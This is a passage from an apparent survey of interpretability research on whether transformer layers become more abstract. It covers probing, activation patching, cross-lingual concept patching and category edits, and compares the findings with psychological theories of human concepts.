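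The models' overall BLiMP scores were close together, which left little variation for any probe to explain, so Agarwal and colleagues also checked individual sentences. For four difficult sets, they compared whether the probe found the relevant link, such as the one between subject and verb, with whether the model passed the same pair. In three of the sets, the two results agreed for only about 40% to 60% of pairs in most models. This is weak agreement, because if a probe finds the link half the time and a model passes 80% of pairs, unrelated results would agree 50% of the time (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2).

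Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, looked for the same gap within each model. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one who should leave, but in "John promised Mary to leave", it is John. Choosing the nearest noun gives the right answer for "told" and the wrong one for "promised". The researchers wrote 48 such items in English, Chinese and German. They checked whether each model preferred the right name in its answers, whether the logit lens did so at any layer, and whether a linear probe could identify the right name. These are the results for five of the seven models, in percent:

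| Model | Model's answers | Logit lens, best layer | Probe, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B Base | 59 | 71 | 94 |
| Qwen3-0.6B Instruct | 51 | 67 | 83 |
| Qwen3-14B Instruct | 79 | 79 | 100 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Base | 57 | 69 | 81 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 56 | 60 | 60 |

The gap was largest for questions about the "promised" type of sentence. A probe identified the right name 90% of the time, but Qwen3-0.6B Instruct, which has had extra training to follow instructions, answered only 25% of these questions correctly. Guessing would be expected to get 50%.

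Two of the paper's own checks make the gap between the probes' accuracy and the models' answers look smaller. When Lu and colleagues tested the probes on verbs left out of their training, accuracy on the "promised" type fell sharply in the six smaller models. Those probes had mostly learned which verb goes with which answer, so the gap in these models comes partly from the probe. In Qwen3-14B Instruct, a probe still identified 94% correctly with new verbs. The model's own answers on these sentences were 58% correct when it had to choose a paraphrase, but 94% correct when the researchers offered both names as options and averaged over the two orders. Its gap therefore comes partly from the prompt.

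### Copying activations from one run to another

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a simple example of patching. One prompt is "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which the model should complete with "linguist". The other prompt has "actor" in place of "linguist". The experiment then has four steps:

1. Run the model on the "linguist" prompt and save its activations.
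2. Run it on the "actor" prompt without any changes and record the scores for both words. This is the clean run.
3. Run the "actor" prompt again, but replace the vector at one layer and token position with the saved one. The later layers continue from the replacement.
4. Compare the scores from the clean and patched runs.

A common measure of the effect uses the logits, which are the scores before softmax turns them into probabilities:

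effect = [patched(linguist) − patched(actor)] − [clean(linguist) − clean(actor)]

Suppose the clean run gives "actor" a logit of 8 and "linguist" 3, and the patched run gives them 4 and 7. The effect is (7 − 4) − (3 − 8) = 8. An effect of zero would mean the patch did not change the difference between the two logits.

Repeating the experiment at every layer and position shows where the information the model uses is located at each layer. In this example, patches changed the model's output when applied at the subject noun in early layers and at the final token in late ones, because attention had copied the information from the noun to the final token in the layers between.

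A large patching effect is not by itself evidence of abstraction. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* patched representations of words with two meanings in Llama-3.2-3B. The overlap between the patched output and the output of the run that supplied the representations rose from about 0.3 for early layers to 0.95 for late ones. A late-layer vector already determines most of what the model will write, so patching it in transfers those particular words.

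To test for abstraction, researchers must take the saved activations from an input with different wording and transfer only what the two inputs share. For example, they can insert a vector from a French sentence about a dog into an English prompt. If the model then writes "dog", the vector carried a meaning that works in both languages, but if it writes "chien", the vector also carried the choice of language.

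An, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Does Deep Learning Learn to Abstract?*, had applied the same principle to training. They taught T5 and GPT-2 to translate between artificial languages, then trained and tested them on a second task with the same grammar but a new vocabulary. Training on the first task raised T5's accuracy on the second from 19% to 72%. When the first task had the same vocabulary as before but a different grammar, accuracy was only 16%, so the benefit came from the shared grammar. The learned grammar was concentrated in a few attention heads in the middle layers.

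### An abstract rule applied to nonsense tokens

The most detailed patching study of an abstract rule is by Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave Llama-3.1 70B sequences of random tokens that followed an ABA or ABB pattern. For example, after "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", the model had to complete "ks ixe" with "ks". Because the tokens were random, the model couldn't rely on having seen them together in training. It was right 95% of the time after two examples.

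Yang and colleagues propose that three groups of attention heads solve the task in sequence:

| Heads | Layers | Position where they act | What they attend to | What they add there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | Early | Third token of each example | The earlier token that it repeats | Which role it has, A or B |
| Symbolic induction | Middle | End of the prompt | Third tokens of the earlier examples | The role of the missing token |
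| Retrieval | Late | End of the prompt | The token with that role in the unfinished example | That token |

At the second "iac", an early head finds the matching "iac" two tokens back. It mainly copies the earlier token's position in the example rather than the token itself, and this position shows that the third token has role A. At the end of the prompt, a middle head collects this role from the completed examples. A late head then looks up which token has role A in "ks ixe" and copies "ks".

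The patching test separates the role from the token by using two prompts with the same correct answer. With one example each, they could look like this:

| Prompt | Completed example | Unfinished example | Rule | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | iac ilege iac | ks ixe | Repeat the first token | ks |
| 2 | ilege iac iac | ixe ks | Repeat the second token | ks |

Copying a vector from prompt 2 into prompt 1 leaves the answer unchanged if the vector carries the token "ks", but should change the answer to "ixe" if it carries the instruction to repeat the second token. Since "ixe" isn't the correct answer to either prompt, copying the other run's output can't produce this change.

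A companion test keeps the rule the same but swaps the last two tokens. One prompt ends in "ks ixe" and the other in "ixe ks", and both require repeating the first token of the pair. Replacing a vector in the first prompt with the corresponding one from the second should have no effect if the vector encodes only the rule, but should change the answer from "ks" to "ixe" if it encodes the answer.

The results followed the proposed order. Patches that changed the role worked at the third token of each example in early layers and at the end of the prompt in middle layers. Patches that changed the token itself worked at the end of the prompt in later layers. For all three groups of heads, removing those with the largest effects quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. When the researchers removed the heads with the smallest effects in the same layers, they had to remove almost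 all the model's heads to get the same reduction.

The role representations were only partly abstract, since the outputs of the early and middle heads still contained some information about the particular tokens. But a classifier trained to distinguish ABA from ABB with one set of tokens was more than 98% accurate on a completely different set, so part of each vector represents the rule regardless of the tokens. In Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, patches from the middle stage also worked between prompts with no tokens in common. When the prompt had no examples, patches from runs with examples raised accuracy from 1% to 56%.

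Yang and colleagues found the same sequence in all the Llama, Gemma and Qwen models they tested, but not clearly in GPT-2, which did poorly on the task. Analogies between letter strings and between words also produced three stages. However, a head's importance for word analogies correlated weakly or even negatively with its importance for the nonsense patterns. The order of the stages seems to be general, although many of the heads are specific to a task.

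GPT-2's failure doesn't come from its size or design. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* trained new models with GPT-2 Small's settings on a similar task. It swapped the average vectors for the two roles at the third token and counted how often the model switched to the answer required by the opposite rule. The answer never switched with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, but it switched nearly every time with 500 or more. Networks without attention also learned roles that could be swapped this way. Varied training data therefore matters more for this kind of abstraction than the transformer's design.

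The same experiments show why correct answers are not enough to establish that a model uses abstract representations. Some models were trained with each token always in the same role. They were almost perfectly accurate on new problems of the same kind, but swapping the roles in their activations had almost no effect. They had learned which role goes with which token, and with a small vocabulary they failed when the researchers reversed the tokens' roles in the problems.

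In Llama, the early layers already represent a role, the middle layers combine roles across examples, and the late layers return to a particular token, so the most abstract step doesn't come last. The late heads still depend on context because they have to find "ks" in the prompt. The account from words to meaning and back predicts this pattern. However, the evidence comes from one family of tasks, and the models trained from scratch applied the rule differently. They had early heads like Llama's but then gradually rotated the vectors at the end of the prompt until the correct token was readable.

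### Concepts shared between languages

Translation is a natural test of abstraction because two words can have the same meaning but share no letters. In 2024, Wendler and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama 2 models and found that intermediate layers often predicted an English word before the last layers produced its equivalent in the requested language. The model may be translating through English, or it may represent a shared concept for which the lens, which can show only words, displays the closest one.

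Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used patching to test whether the concept and the language are separate. Each prompt gave Llama 2 7B five example translations and then a word to translate. In one pair of prompts, the model had to translate the German word for "book" into Italian and the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. The researchers copied the vector at the end of the "book" prompt into the same place in the "lemon" prompt, one layer at a time. The output depended on the layer:

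| Layer patched (0 to 31) | Most likely output |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

Between layers 12 and 16, the patch changed the output language but not the concept, so at that depth the vector at the end of the prompt already represents the language but not yet the concept. From layer 17, the vector represents both, so this experiment alone can't show whether the concept is represented independently of the language.

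In a further test of this, Dumas and colleagues averaged the vectors for "book" from prompts in several languages and replaced the vector for "lemon" in another prompt with the average, at the position of the word itself. The model translated the concept of a book into the receiving prompt's target language, and did so better than with a vector from a single prompt. This suggests that the languages share a representation of the concept, since averaging separate representations should have produced an unusable mixture. Results were similar in six other models.

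The improvement could come from removing an ambiguity rather than from greater abstraction, because a word in one language may have several senses and its translations usually share only one of them. Either way, the result shows that the model can use the average to produce a word, whereas the earlier finding showed only that averages of translations contain much of a sentence's meaning.

The averaged vectors worked when the researchers started patching anywhere from layer 0 to layer 15, and failed when they started at layer 16 or later. The concept appeared at the end of the prompt at almost exactly the same depth. The simplest explanation is that attention copies the concept from the word to the end of the prompt around layer 16, so patching the word after that is too late.

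*Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) shows that a patch can easily seem to carry a concept when it carries only a language. Qian and Scherrer found sentences that Gemma 3 4B translates well in one direction and poorly in another, then copied the vector at the end of the successful prompt into the failing one. As controls, they used a vector from an unrelated sentence, an average over many successful prompts, and the average difference between successful and failing prompts.

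In pairs where the successful translation was into English, patches at layers 15 and 16 made the model switch to English. They raised similarity to the correct English translation by 8.0 and 28.5 points over the unpatched output, on a 100-point scale. A control vector from an unrelated sentence raised it by almost the same amounts, 7.8 and 28.5 points, so these gains are not evidence that the patches transferred meaning. The matching vector did better than the unrelated one only from layer 17.

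The same layer stood out in a reading test with four answer options. The researchers copied vectors from a language in which the model had answered correctly into one in which it had failed. Accuracy was 22% when they copied the vector at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. When the vector came from a different question, accuracy stayed near the 25% expected from guessing.

This shows that the model has worked out the answer by layer 17, but it's weaker evidence of a meaning shared across languages. The options have the same letters in every language, so the vector may carry only the letter of the answer, such as "B". In the translation test where both prompts asked for the same language, the vector may carry only the first word of a good translation. Dumas and colleagues' averages avoid this problem because they come from the word to be translated, before the prompt reaches the answer.

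In both studies, a language signal reaches the end of the prompt shortly before the content does, and the content arrives near the middle layers. The studies differ on when a specific non-English output language is determined. In Llama 2, a patch could already switch the output to Italian at layer 12 of 32, while in Gemma the specific language became clear only around layer 24 of 34. Some of the Gemma tests used closely related languages such as Norwegian and Swedish, which may be harder to separate than Italian and Chinese. Whether language or content comes first also depends on the task. Dumas and colleagues note that Fierro and colleagues found content arriving before language when models recalled facts in several languages.

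### Changing the category of a word

A category hierarchy allows a different test, because "golfer", "athlete" and "worker" can all describe the same person at different levels of generality. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026) tests whether editing an item's vector can change a model's answer about the item's category. It studies hierarchies of places, people, organizations, organisms and research topics in four Llama and Qwen models.

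They first looked for a direction for each category. For Tokyo and Japan, for example, they approximated the way the model gets from the item to its category with a linear function:

parent ≈ W · child + b

Here "child" is the vector for Tokyo at one layer and "parent" is the vector for Japan at a later one. The researchers estimated W and b from how small changes to the child's vector affect the parent's. They then applied the function in reverse to find the direction that the vectors of places in Japan should share. To move an item from an old category to a new one, they edited its last token:

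h ← h + β ‖h‖ (v_new − v_old)

The two v's are the directions for the categories, and β sets the strength of the edit relative to the length of h. An edit succeeded if the model then gave the new category a higher probability than the old one. The researchers estimated the function on some branches of each hierarchy and tested it on others. For example, they estimated it on places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania, then tested it on places in Asia and Africa.

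In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions identified the right category 75% of the time. After editing, the model ranked the new category above the old one in 56% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random directions of the same length. This is a fairly lenient standard. In a related test, the new category became the model's top choice among all the options in 31% of cases, up from 1% without the edit.

Success depended heavily on which layers the researchers edited:

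| Layers edited (of 32) | Share of successful edits |
|---|---|
| All | 0.56 |
| 1–10 | 0.40 |
| 12–21 | 0.04 |
| 21–30 | 0.002 |

The model may still represent categories at the item's position after the first 10 layers. The edit changes only that position, but the model produces its answer at the end of the prompt. Sakata and colleagues suggest that once attention has copied the category there, changing the item has little effect even if its vector still represents the category. This explanation fits the translation results and the earlier experiment in which replacing "Italy" with "France" stopped changing the answer in later layers.

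The prompts make an early transfer especially likely because they listed the possible categories between the item and the answer, so information from the item could reach the tokens of each option in the early layers. The directions may also suit some layers better than others, since the researchers estimated each one from a single layer and then added it at many layers.

The success at layers 1 to 10 shows that the edit has to be made early. It doesn't show that those layers normally represent the category, because a vector added at layer 5 can still be in the residual stream at layer 15. To find out when the model computes the category, researchers would need to patch in activations from runs on real items and test every position, including the options and the end of the prompt.

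Some edits also affected broader categories. When the researchers changed the parent of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, the model also favored Northern Africa over Western Asia, and Africa over Asia. For places where all three levels should change, the edit succeeded 30% of the time for the direct parent, 56% for the next level and 63% for the highest.

In at least 33% of cases (63% minus 30%), the continent changed but the country didn't. This would rarely happen if the model looked up the new country and then inferred the continent from it. The directions probably encode the broad region directly, which is easier to change than the exact country.

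The layer results combine all levels of the hierarchy, so they can't show whether a broad category such as "athlete" takes effect at a different depth from a narrow one such as "golfer". These experiments therefore don't include the strict test of category level described at the start, which would compare those depths.

### When a patch fails or misleads

A patch may fail only because it was made in the wrong place. In the translation experiments, patching the original word in late layers failed, while patching the end of the prompt in those same layers succeeded. Someone who tested only the word would have concluded that the late layers don't represent the concept, and someone who tested only the end would have concluded the same about the early layers. Qian and Scherrer found a similar case with related languages. A few directions in the later layers distinguished the languages, but changing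 those directions at the end of the prompt didn't change the language of the output.

Patches can also put the model into a state it would never reach by itself. For example, an average of several vectors is usually shorter than each of them. Two vectors of length 1 at right angles have an average of length 0.71. Qian and Scherrer therefore rescaled their averages to a normal length, so that a failure couldn't come from the length alone. A copied vector has a natural length and direction, but the rest of the prompt may contradict it. When the researchers copied a vector from an unrelated sentence at layer 17, the translations were worse than with no patch.

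Another risk of adding a direction is that, at high enough strength, it can change the output for reasons unrelated to the direction's meaning. Lu and colleagues added the direction that their probe had used to identify the right name. At moderate strengths, this corrected none of the wrong answers, and at high strengths it pushed the model toward one of the two options regardless of which was right. A researcher who looked only at items where that option was correct could mistake this for success.

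Copying whole vectors worked better in the same study. Lu and colleagues copied vectors from sentences the model had interpreted correctly and subtracted the effect of copying vectors from sentences it had misinterpreted. In two models without instruction training, copying corrected the most answers at or near the layer where the probe was most accurate. In two instruction-trained Qwen models, it worked best about ten layers after the probe's most accurate layer. In the smaller Qwen model, the net share of corrected answers rose from −5% at layer 20 to 37% at layer 26.

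Lu and colleagues conclude that instruction training delays the point at which the model can use the information. The evidence for a delay is thin. The test set has only 24 sentences of the difficult type, and the researchers didn't patch any layer before the probe's best one, so they would have missed a stronger effect earlier. Still, the result shows that the layer with the highest probe accuracy isn't always the layer where a change has the most effect. Sakata and colleagues also found that instruction training reduced the effect of their category edits by 7 to 10 percentage points, but reduced the accuracy of reading categories by only 4 to 5.

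Finally, a direction that works on one subject may not work on another. In Llama 3.1 8B, functions that Sakata and colleagues estimated from one hierarchy, such as places, could often identify categories in another, such as people. Edits based on these functions were much less successful, and almost never worked for some pairs of hierarchies. So the model doesn't seem to use a single direction for "belongs to a broader category" for every subject, even though a probe can find signs of one.

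A new prompt format could cause the same problem, because the surrounding tokens differ and the direction may have to affect the answer through different computations. One could test this by estimating the directions from plain statements such as "Cairo is part of Egypt" and using them to change the model's answers to multiple-choice questions. If the edits worked only in the original format, the direction would depend partly on how the prompt presents the category.

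## Theories of human conceptual abstraction and how layers compare

Researchers who say that layers become more abstract are using a term from the study of human concepts. Psychologists disagree about what the term means, particularly about the role of context. In several of their theories, people abstract by ignoring context, whereas the usual claim about layers is that they become more abstract as the model incorporates more of it.

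The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou distinguished six senses of "abstraction" in *Abstraction in perceptual symbol systems* (2003). *On abstraction* lists them as having a category at all, generalizing across its members, storing a summary of them, storing only a sparse sketch of them, applying a summary flexibly to different tasks, and thinking about something that isn't a physical object.

Experiments on layers have tested at least three of these senses. Probes that must work on new words test generalization, and the average of a sentence's translations is a kind of summary. Probes for concreteness test the last sense, which is separate from category level because "fruit" is more general than "apple" but no less physical.

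Hampton (2003), in *Abstraction and context in concept representation*, breaks abstraction into steps. People keep only the relevant information, represent a type of thing rather than the individuals they have encountered, and arrange types in a hierarchy that determines which questions make sense. For example, it makes sense to ask about a car's age but not its beliefs.

Hampton illustrates the loss of detail with a small neural network that sorts items into categories. If its middle layer has too few units to give every item its own pattern, the network loses some differences between items and behaves as if it had stored one typical example per category. With more units, it can store each item separately. A transformer has no such bottleneck because its residual stream has the same width at every layer, so any tendency of later layers to drop detail must come from training.

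### Theories that remove context

Hampton treats independence from context as central to abstraction. A scene in *Casablanca* makes sense only within that film, while Newton's laws of motion apply almost anywhere. Hampton takes it as initial evidence that a concept is not very abstract if people use it differently in different situations. Ethayarajh found that a word's vectors differ more from sentence to sentence in deeper layers, which by this standard would count against the claim that those layers are more abstract.

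In *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010), Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman propose that people think more abstractly about things further from their direct experience. Something can be distant in time, in space or socially, or because it is hypothetical. For example, someone might think of a vacation next year as a chance to rest, but of one tomorrow as a list of things to pack.

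The theory doesn't cover neural networks, and distance in a text is only loosely similar to distance from oneself. If the analogy held, a layer would keep the exact wording of nearby text but only the gist of distant text. The passkey test showed that models can recall the exact wording of distant text when a task requires it, so distance doesn't force them to keep only the gist. They might still do so by default, which could be tested by repeating the synonym test suggested earlier at different distances.

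Gilead, Trope and Liberman (2020) come closest to describing a stack of layers. They propose a hierarchy that starts with representations tied to one sense, such as sight, continues with representations that combine the senses, and ends with categories, which people form largely through social interaction and language. They argue that these levels differ in kind, so a model built this way should show distinct stages, similar to those in the four-stage account of Lad and colleagues, rather than a gradual rise in abstraction. But a text model has no counterpart to the lower levels, which makes the comparison awkward. Its input already consists of words, many of which name categories.

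### Theories that keep context in

In *Putting concepts into context*, Yee and Thompson-Schill (2016) argue that concepts have no context-free core. In one experiment they review, reading "lemon" helped people process "daffodil", which is also yellow, but only after an unrelated task had drawn their attention to color. In another, people making hand movements had more trouble naming things they often handled, such as pencils, than things they didn't, such as tigers.

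Barsalou's theory of situated simulation also treats context as part of a concept. According to *Situated simulation in the human conceptual system* (2003), a person who thinks of something simulates a particular instance in a particular setting to prepare for action. Barsalou's later chapter *Situated Conceptualization* (2015) gives the example of someone thinking of a bicycle, who might imagine riding it cautiously along a busy street rather than picture it against an empty background. Barsalou concludes that abstraction is a skill of interpreting a category's members as the occasion demands, and that memory holds no permanent, complete abstraction of the category.

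If layers worked like this, deeper layers would produce a different vector for "bicycle" in each situation rather than converging on one, and a probe trained on one kind of situation might fail on another. The first prediction fits the measurements of self-similarity. The second is harder to assess because most probing studies train and test on the same kind of text.

Yee and Thompson-Schill accept that people have general knowledge, and they explain it with recurrent networks like those of Jeffrey Elman, which learned to predict the next word in a sequence. The network's connections store what many encounters with a thing have in common, and this is the general concept. If a person usually squeezes lemons, squeezing becomes part of the concept of a lemon. A dog's bark during one of those encounters leaves almost no trace, because it rarely happens again. The network's activity at any moment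 depends on both its connections and the current situation.

This division applies to language models too. During training, the weights come to encode what a word's many contexts have in common, and each run applies those weights to one context. A model can therefore abstract over contexts while it learns and still depend on context at every layer when it runs.

### One word in four sentences

An invented example with the word "bank" shows when the two views conflict. In each of these sentences, the words that determine the sense come before "bank", so a decoder can use them:

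- "She borrowed money from the bank."
- "He opened an account at the bank."
- "They moored the boat at the bank."
- "We fished from the bank."

Suppose "bank" has the same embedding in all four sentences, as it does in a real model. A layer that represents only the word's sense gives "bank" one vector in both money sentences and an orthogonal one in both river sentences. Another layer starts with the same sense vectors and adds a vector for a detail specific to each sentence, such as fishing. If each added vector is as long as the sense vector and orthogonal to both sense vectors and the other added vectors, two "bank" vectors with the same sense have a cosine similarity of 0.5.

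| Layer | Cosine, same sense | Cosine, different senses | Average of all six pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sense only | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Sense and sentence details | 0.5 | 0 | 0.17 |

Two of the six pairs share a sense, so the average for the sense-only layer is 2/6, or about 0.33. By this average, which is Ethayarajh's self-similarity, the layer with sentence details depends most on context. But the sense-only layer is more abstract, because it uses context only to determine the word's sense and so represents borrowing money and opening an account the same way.

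The psychological theories and the claim about layers are compatible here, because Hampton's criterion is how many situations the finished representation applies to, not how much text went into it. A study could measure both by reporting the first two columns separately instead of the average, which mixes them.

Abstraction and context dependence conflict when a word is general rather than ambiguous. Hampton describes experiments in which people processed "coffee" more easily after reading "the trucker sipped the beverage". When people read about a hungry family watching a cook take a bird out of the oven, they don't picture a bird that sings and flies. Hampton calls this instantiation, the reverse of abstraction, because context fills a general concept with specific details. If a language model does the same, its vector for "beverage" should move toward "coffee" in the layers that incorporate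 information from "trucker", and context dependence would rise as abstraction fell.

Models may be especially likely to work in this direction because they start with a word such as "apple", which covers all apples until context narrows it, whereas people see individual apples and have to form the category from them. Hampton represents the concept as a set of properties with ranges, such as 4 to 15 centimeters for size and red, green, brown or yellow for color. The phrase "a small green apple" narrows both ranges, so a layer that combines these words represents something less abstract than "apple" alone.

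### Order of learning and order of layers

A taxonomy orders concepts by generality, from "beagle" to "dog" to "animal". Children and models also learn concepts in some order, and when a trained model processes a text, concepts may become readable in some order across its layers. These orders can differ from one another.

Eleanor Rosch and colleagues (1976) found that the middle level of a taxonomy, which they called the basic level, is special for people. People list few features that all furniture shares, many that all chairs share, and hardly any more for kitchen chairs. Hampton explains that basic-level terms are the most general ones people can easily picture and are typically the first nouns children learn. The basic level can shift with expertise.

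If layers followed the same priority, "dog" would become readable from "beagle" before either "animal" or the details that distinguish a beagle from other dogs, so depth would not match generality. The existing experiments don't test this. Diera and Scherp compared relations to more general and more specific words but didn't separate basic-level words from the rest.

Rogers and McClelland (2004) studied the order of learning with a neural network trained on facts about plants and animals. The network first learned to distinguish plants from animals, then birds from fish, and only later one bird from another. It learned the broad distinctions first because more items share the properties behind them. In a set of four plants and four animals, the fact that animals can move changes the weights in a similar way four times per round of training, while the fact that a canary can sing does so only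 once.

This is compatible with Rosch's finding that children say "dog" before "animal", because that finding concerns naming, and a child can treat animals differently from plants before knowing a word for either. Hampton describes a similar trend in adults who learn new categories in the laboratory. Early in learning, a model that stores one typical example per category fits their answers, but later a model that stores individual items fits them better.

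Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, looked for this order in GPT-2 small, using 450 versions of the model saved over 400,000 training steps. One comparison used 35 verbs of giving, such as "sell", and 36 verbs of motion, such as "walk". After "gave it to the", a trained model should predict a recipient such as "family", and after "walked to the", a place such as "airport".

For each verb, Jian and Manning averaged the model's next-word probabilities over many sentences. They then compared every pair of verbs using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

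JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

P and Q are the two verbs' probabilities, M is their average, and KL is the divergence used earlier to compare intact and altered models. JS is 0 if P and Q are identical. If one verb gives "family" a probability of 0.8 and "airport" 0.2, and the other gives the reverse, JS is about 0.19.

Jian and Manning found that verbs of giving and verbs of motion separated 50 steps before verbs within each class began to differ. The order would be reversed if the model learned verbs one at a time. In a second comparison, between verbs such as "meet" and verbs such as "spray", both changes began at the same time. Differences between individual verbs then kept growing until the end of training. In a simple baseline that only counted which words occurred near each verb, some differences between individual verbs appeared before the classes separated.

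The evidence that the model learns classes before individual verbs is mixed, since only one of the two comparisons shows it. The 50-step lead may also come partly from the measures, because the test for classes uses only the ranking of the divergences and can detect a consistent difference while all the divergences are still tiny. The results are better evidence against the opposite account, in which the model memorizes individual verbs first and generalizes later.

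Jian and Manning measured only the model's output, so their results don't show which layers a distinction between classes depends on. The text passed through all 12 layers at every step of training, and a distinction that appears at step 300 could depend on layer 2, layer 10 or several layers together. A class that the model learns early in training therefore isn't necessarily readable in an early layer.

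A second model shows that categories learned early in training can be represented best at a late layer. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, grouped the vectors of common nouns at each layer of OLMo-7B and compared the groups with human categories such as birds and furniture. Most of the agreement developed within the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps. At that stage, agreement was highest at a late layer, layer 29. By late in training, the best layer had moved toward the input, to layer 23. The exact layers are uncertain because the scores fluctuated between saved versions of the model.

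The closest human counterpart to the order of layers is the time course of recognizing one thing. Yee and Thompson-Schill describe experiments in which people saw four objects and then heard the name of one. After seeing the objects for one second, people who heard "Frisbee" tended to look at a slice of pizza, because both things can be round, even though the pictured slice was triangular. They didn't tend to look at glue when they heard "tape", although glue and tape have similar uses. After two seconds, the pattern reversed.

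This apparent progression from appearance to something more abstract isn't fixed. In some experiments that used spoken words without pictures, information about an object's use came before information about its appearance. If layers resemble this process, the order in which properties become readable should change with the task and the form of the input, as the order of language and content did in the patching studies.

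### Matching people's categories and typical examples

Shani and colleagues made the most extensive comparison between layers and human concepts. They used 1,049 items in 34 categories from psychology experiments of the 1970s, in which people rated how typical each item was of its category (a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin). The researchers put each item into the sentence "This is a [word]." and recorded its vector at every layer of more than 40 models with up to 72 billion parameters.

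They then used k-means to sort the vectors into as many groups as there were human categories, with the members of each group as close to the group's average as possible. They measured the agreement between these groups and the human categories with adjusted mutual information (AMI), which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings. The average score was about 0.45 for the input embeddings and about 0.55 for each model's best layer. The best layer was usually in the middle or later part of the model, and scores declined in the final layers.

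This rise is evidence that this kind of abstraction can increase with depth without any informative context, because the sentence was the same for every item. The words "This is a" don't indicate whether the next word names a bird or a piece of furniture, so the layers must have drawn the category from the item itself.

Some of the increase may have simpler causes, though. Items averaged about two tokens in most of the models, so the early layers may first have had to join word pieces. Picking the best of dozens of layers also raises the score slightly. Repeating the analysis with single-token words would address the first problem, and choosing the layer on one half of the items and scoring it on the other would address the second.

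To test typicality, Shani and colleagues measured the cosine between each item and its category name, such as "robin" and "bird", and checked whether people judged items with a higher cosine to be more typical. The correlations were weak, reaching 0.38 for BERT's input embeddings but staying below 0.15 for most decoders. The layers that matched human categories best did worse on typicality than the input embeddings did. Shani and colleagues conclude that models represent category membership and typicality at different depths.

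This trade-off is plausible, since a layer that groups robins and penguins together as birds may well lose some of what makes the robin more typical. It also fits the idea that abstraction discards differences. But cosine similarity can mislead, as Timkey and van Schijndel showed, and the drop in typicality might shrink if researchers standardized the vectors.

Cosine similarity also doesn't distinguish category membership from other kinds of similarity. For example, "raven" is close to both "crow" and "bird". Regneri and colleagues could tell these two kinds of pairs apart 84% of the time using BERT's attention weights, so the model has information about membership that a single cosine could miss.

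Human typicality ratings also depend on point of view. Hampton reports an experiment by Barsalou in which students rated how typical various vehicles were from the point of view of a farmer or a suburban housewife. The rankings changed radically with the point of view, although the students agreed with each other about each one. The sentence "This is a tractor" specifies no point of view, so a weak match between a model's rankings and one set of human ratings might mean that the model lacks the right context. Researchers could give a model the same points of view and test whether the rankings from its deeper layers change as the students' rankings did.

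Bogdan's probes gave a third result, predicting judgments of relatedness best from layers somewhat before the middle of a small Llama model. The studies used different models and methods, so the exact depths aren't comparable, but they give no sign of a single layer where a model's concepts are most like a person's.

### Whether models compress more than people

Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress concepts more efficiently than people, who keep more detail because it helps them reason flexibly. They score a grouping of items by adding two costs:

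L = complexity + β × distortion

Complexity is the number of bits that an item's group gives about the item's identity. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the average vector of its group, and β sets how much distortion counts toward L. A lower L means a more efficient grouping. The groups that k-means found in the models' vectors always had a lower L than the human categories.

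However, the comparison favors the models from the start, because k-means chooses groups to minimize distortion in the same vectors that the score uses. Suppose four items are at 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line. K-means groups 0 with 1 and 10 with 11, for a distortion of 0.25. If people instead group 0 with 10 and 1 with 11, the distortion is 25. Both groupings have a complexity of 1 bit, so with β = 1 their scores are 1.25 and 26.

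People would get the worse score no matter how well their categories suited their own knowledge of the items. The result shows that human categories differ from the groups most compact in a model's vectors, which the AMI scores had already shown. It doesn't show that people compress less. A fairer test would also measure both groupings in a space based on human judgments, such as similarity ratings.

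### Similar judgments from different processes

The best argument for a structure shared by people and models is that all of the models Shani and colleagues tested matched human categories better than chance, despite large differences in size and design. Feathers, nests and flight go together in the world, so people who see birds and models trained on text about them can both learn to group birds together. Models also seem to learn some broad distinctions at least as early as narrow ones, as people do in Rogers and McClelland's theory.

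But a model can form categories similar to those of humans without forming them the way humans do. Word2Vec and GloVe have no stack of layers, and they give each word one vector, based on the words that occur near it, that stays the same in every context. They still matched human categories about as well as many modern models did at their best layer. Agreement with human categories is therefore weak evidence for any particular sequence of steps inside a transformer.

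People identify typical members of a category faster than unusual ones. This could be because they compare each item with a stored prototype, or just because they encounter typical items more often. Hampton found evidence for both explanations. How common an item was best predicted people's speed when the task was easy, but similarity to the prototype mattered more when they had to rule out closely related items. A model's vector for "robin" could likewise be close to its vector for "bird" because the model represents a robin as a typical bird, or because the two words often occur together.

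Jian and Manning rightly conclude only that a model can learn word classes from text, not that children learn them the same way. Some theories of language learning hold that children are born with certain categories, while GPT-2 starts training with none.

Researchers could get stronger evidence by comparing intermediate steps as well as final judgments. Hampton found that people say pet birds live in cages, but don't say this of pets or birds in general. Hampton attributes this to people thinking of a particular kind of pet bird, such as a parrot, and reporting what is true of it. A language model might give the same answer just because "pet bird" and "cage" often occur together. If the model works as Hampton thinks people do, "parrot" should become readable in its activations no later than "cage", and replacing the parrot information with falcon information should make the model less likely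 to mention a cage.

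## Matching layers to recordings of the human brain

Researchers can compare a model's layers with people's brain activity as they understand language, as well as with the judgments they give afterward. In a typical study, people listen to a story while a scanner records their brain activity. The researchers then run the same words through a language model and check which layer's vectors best predict the recordings.

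### What an encoding model measures

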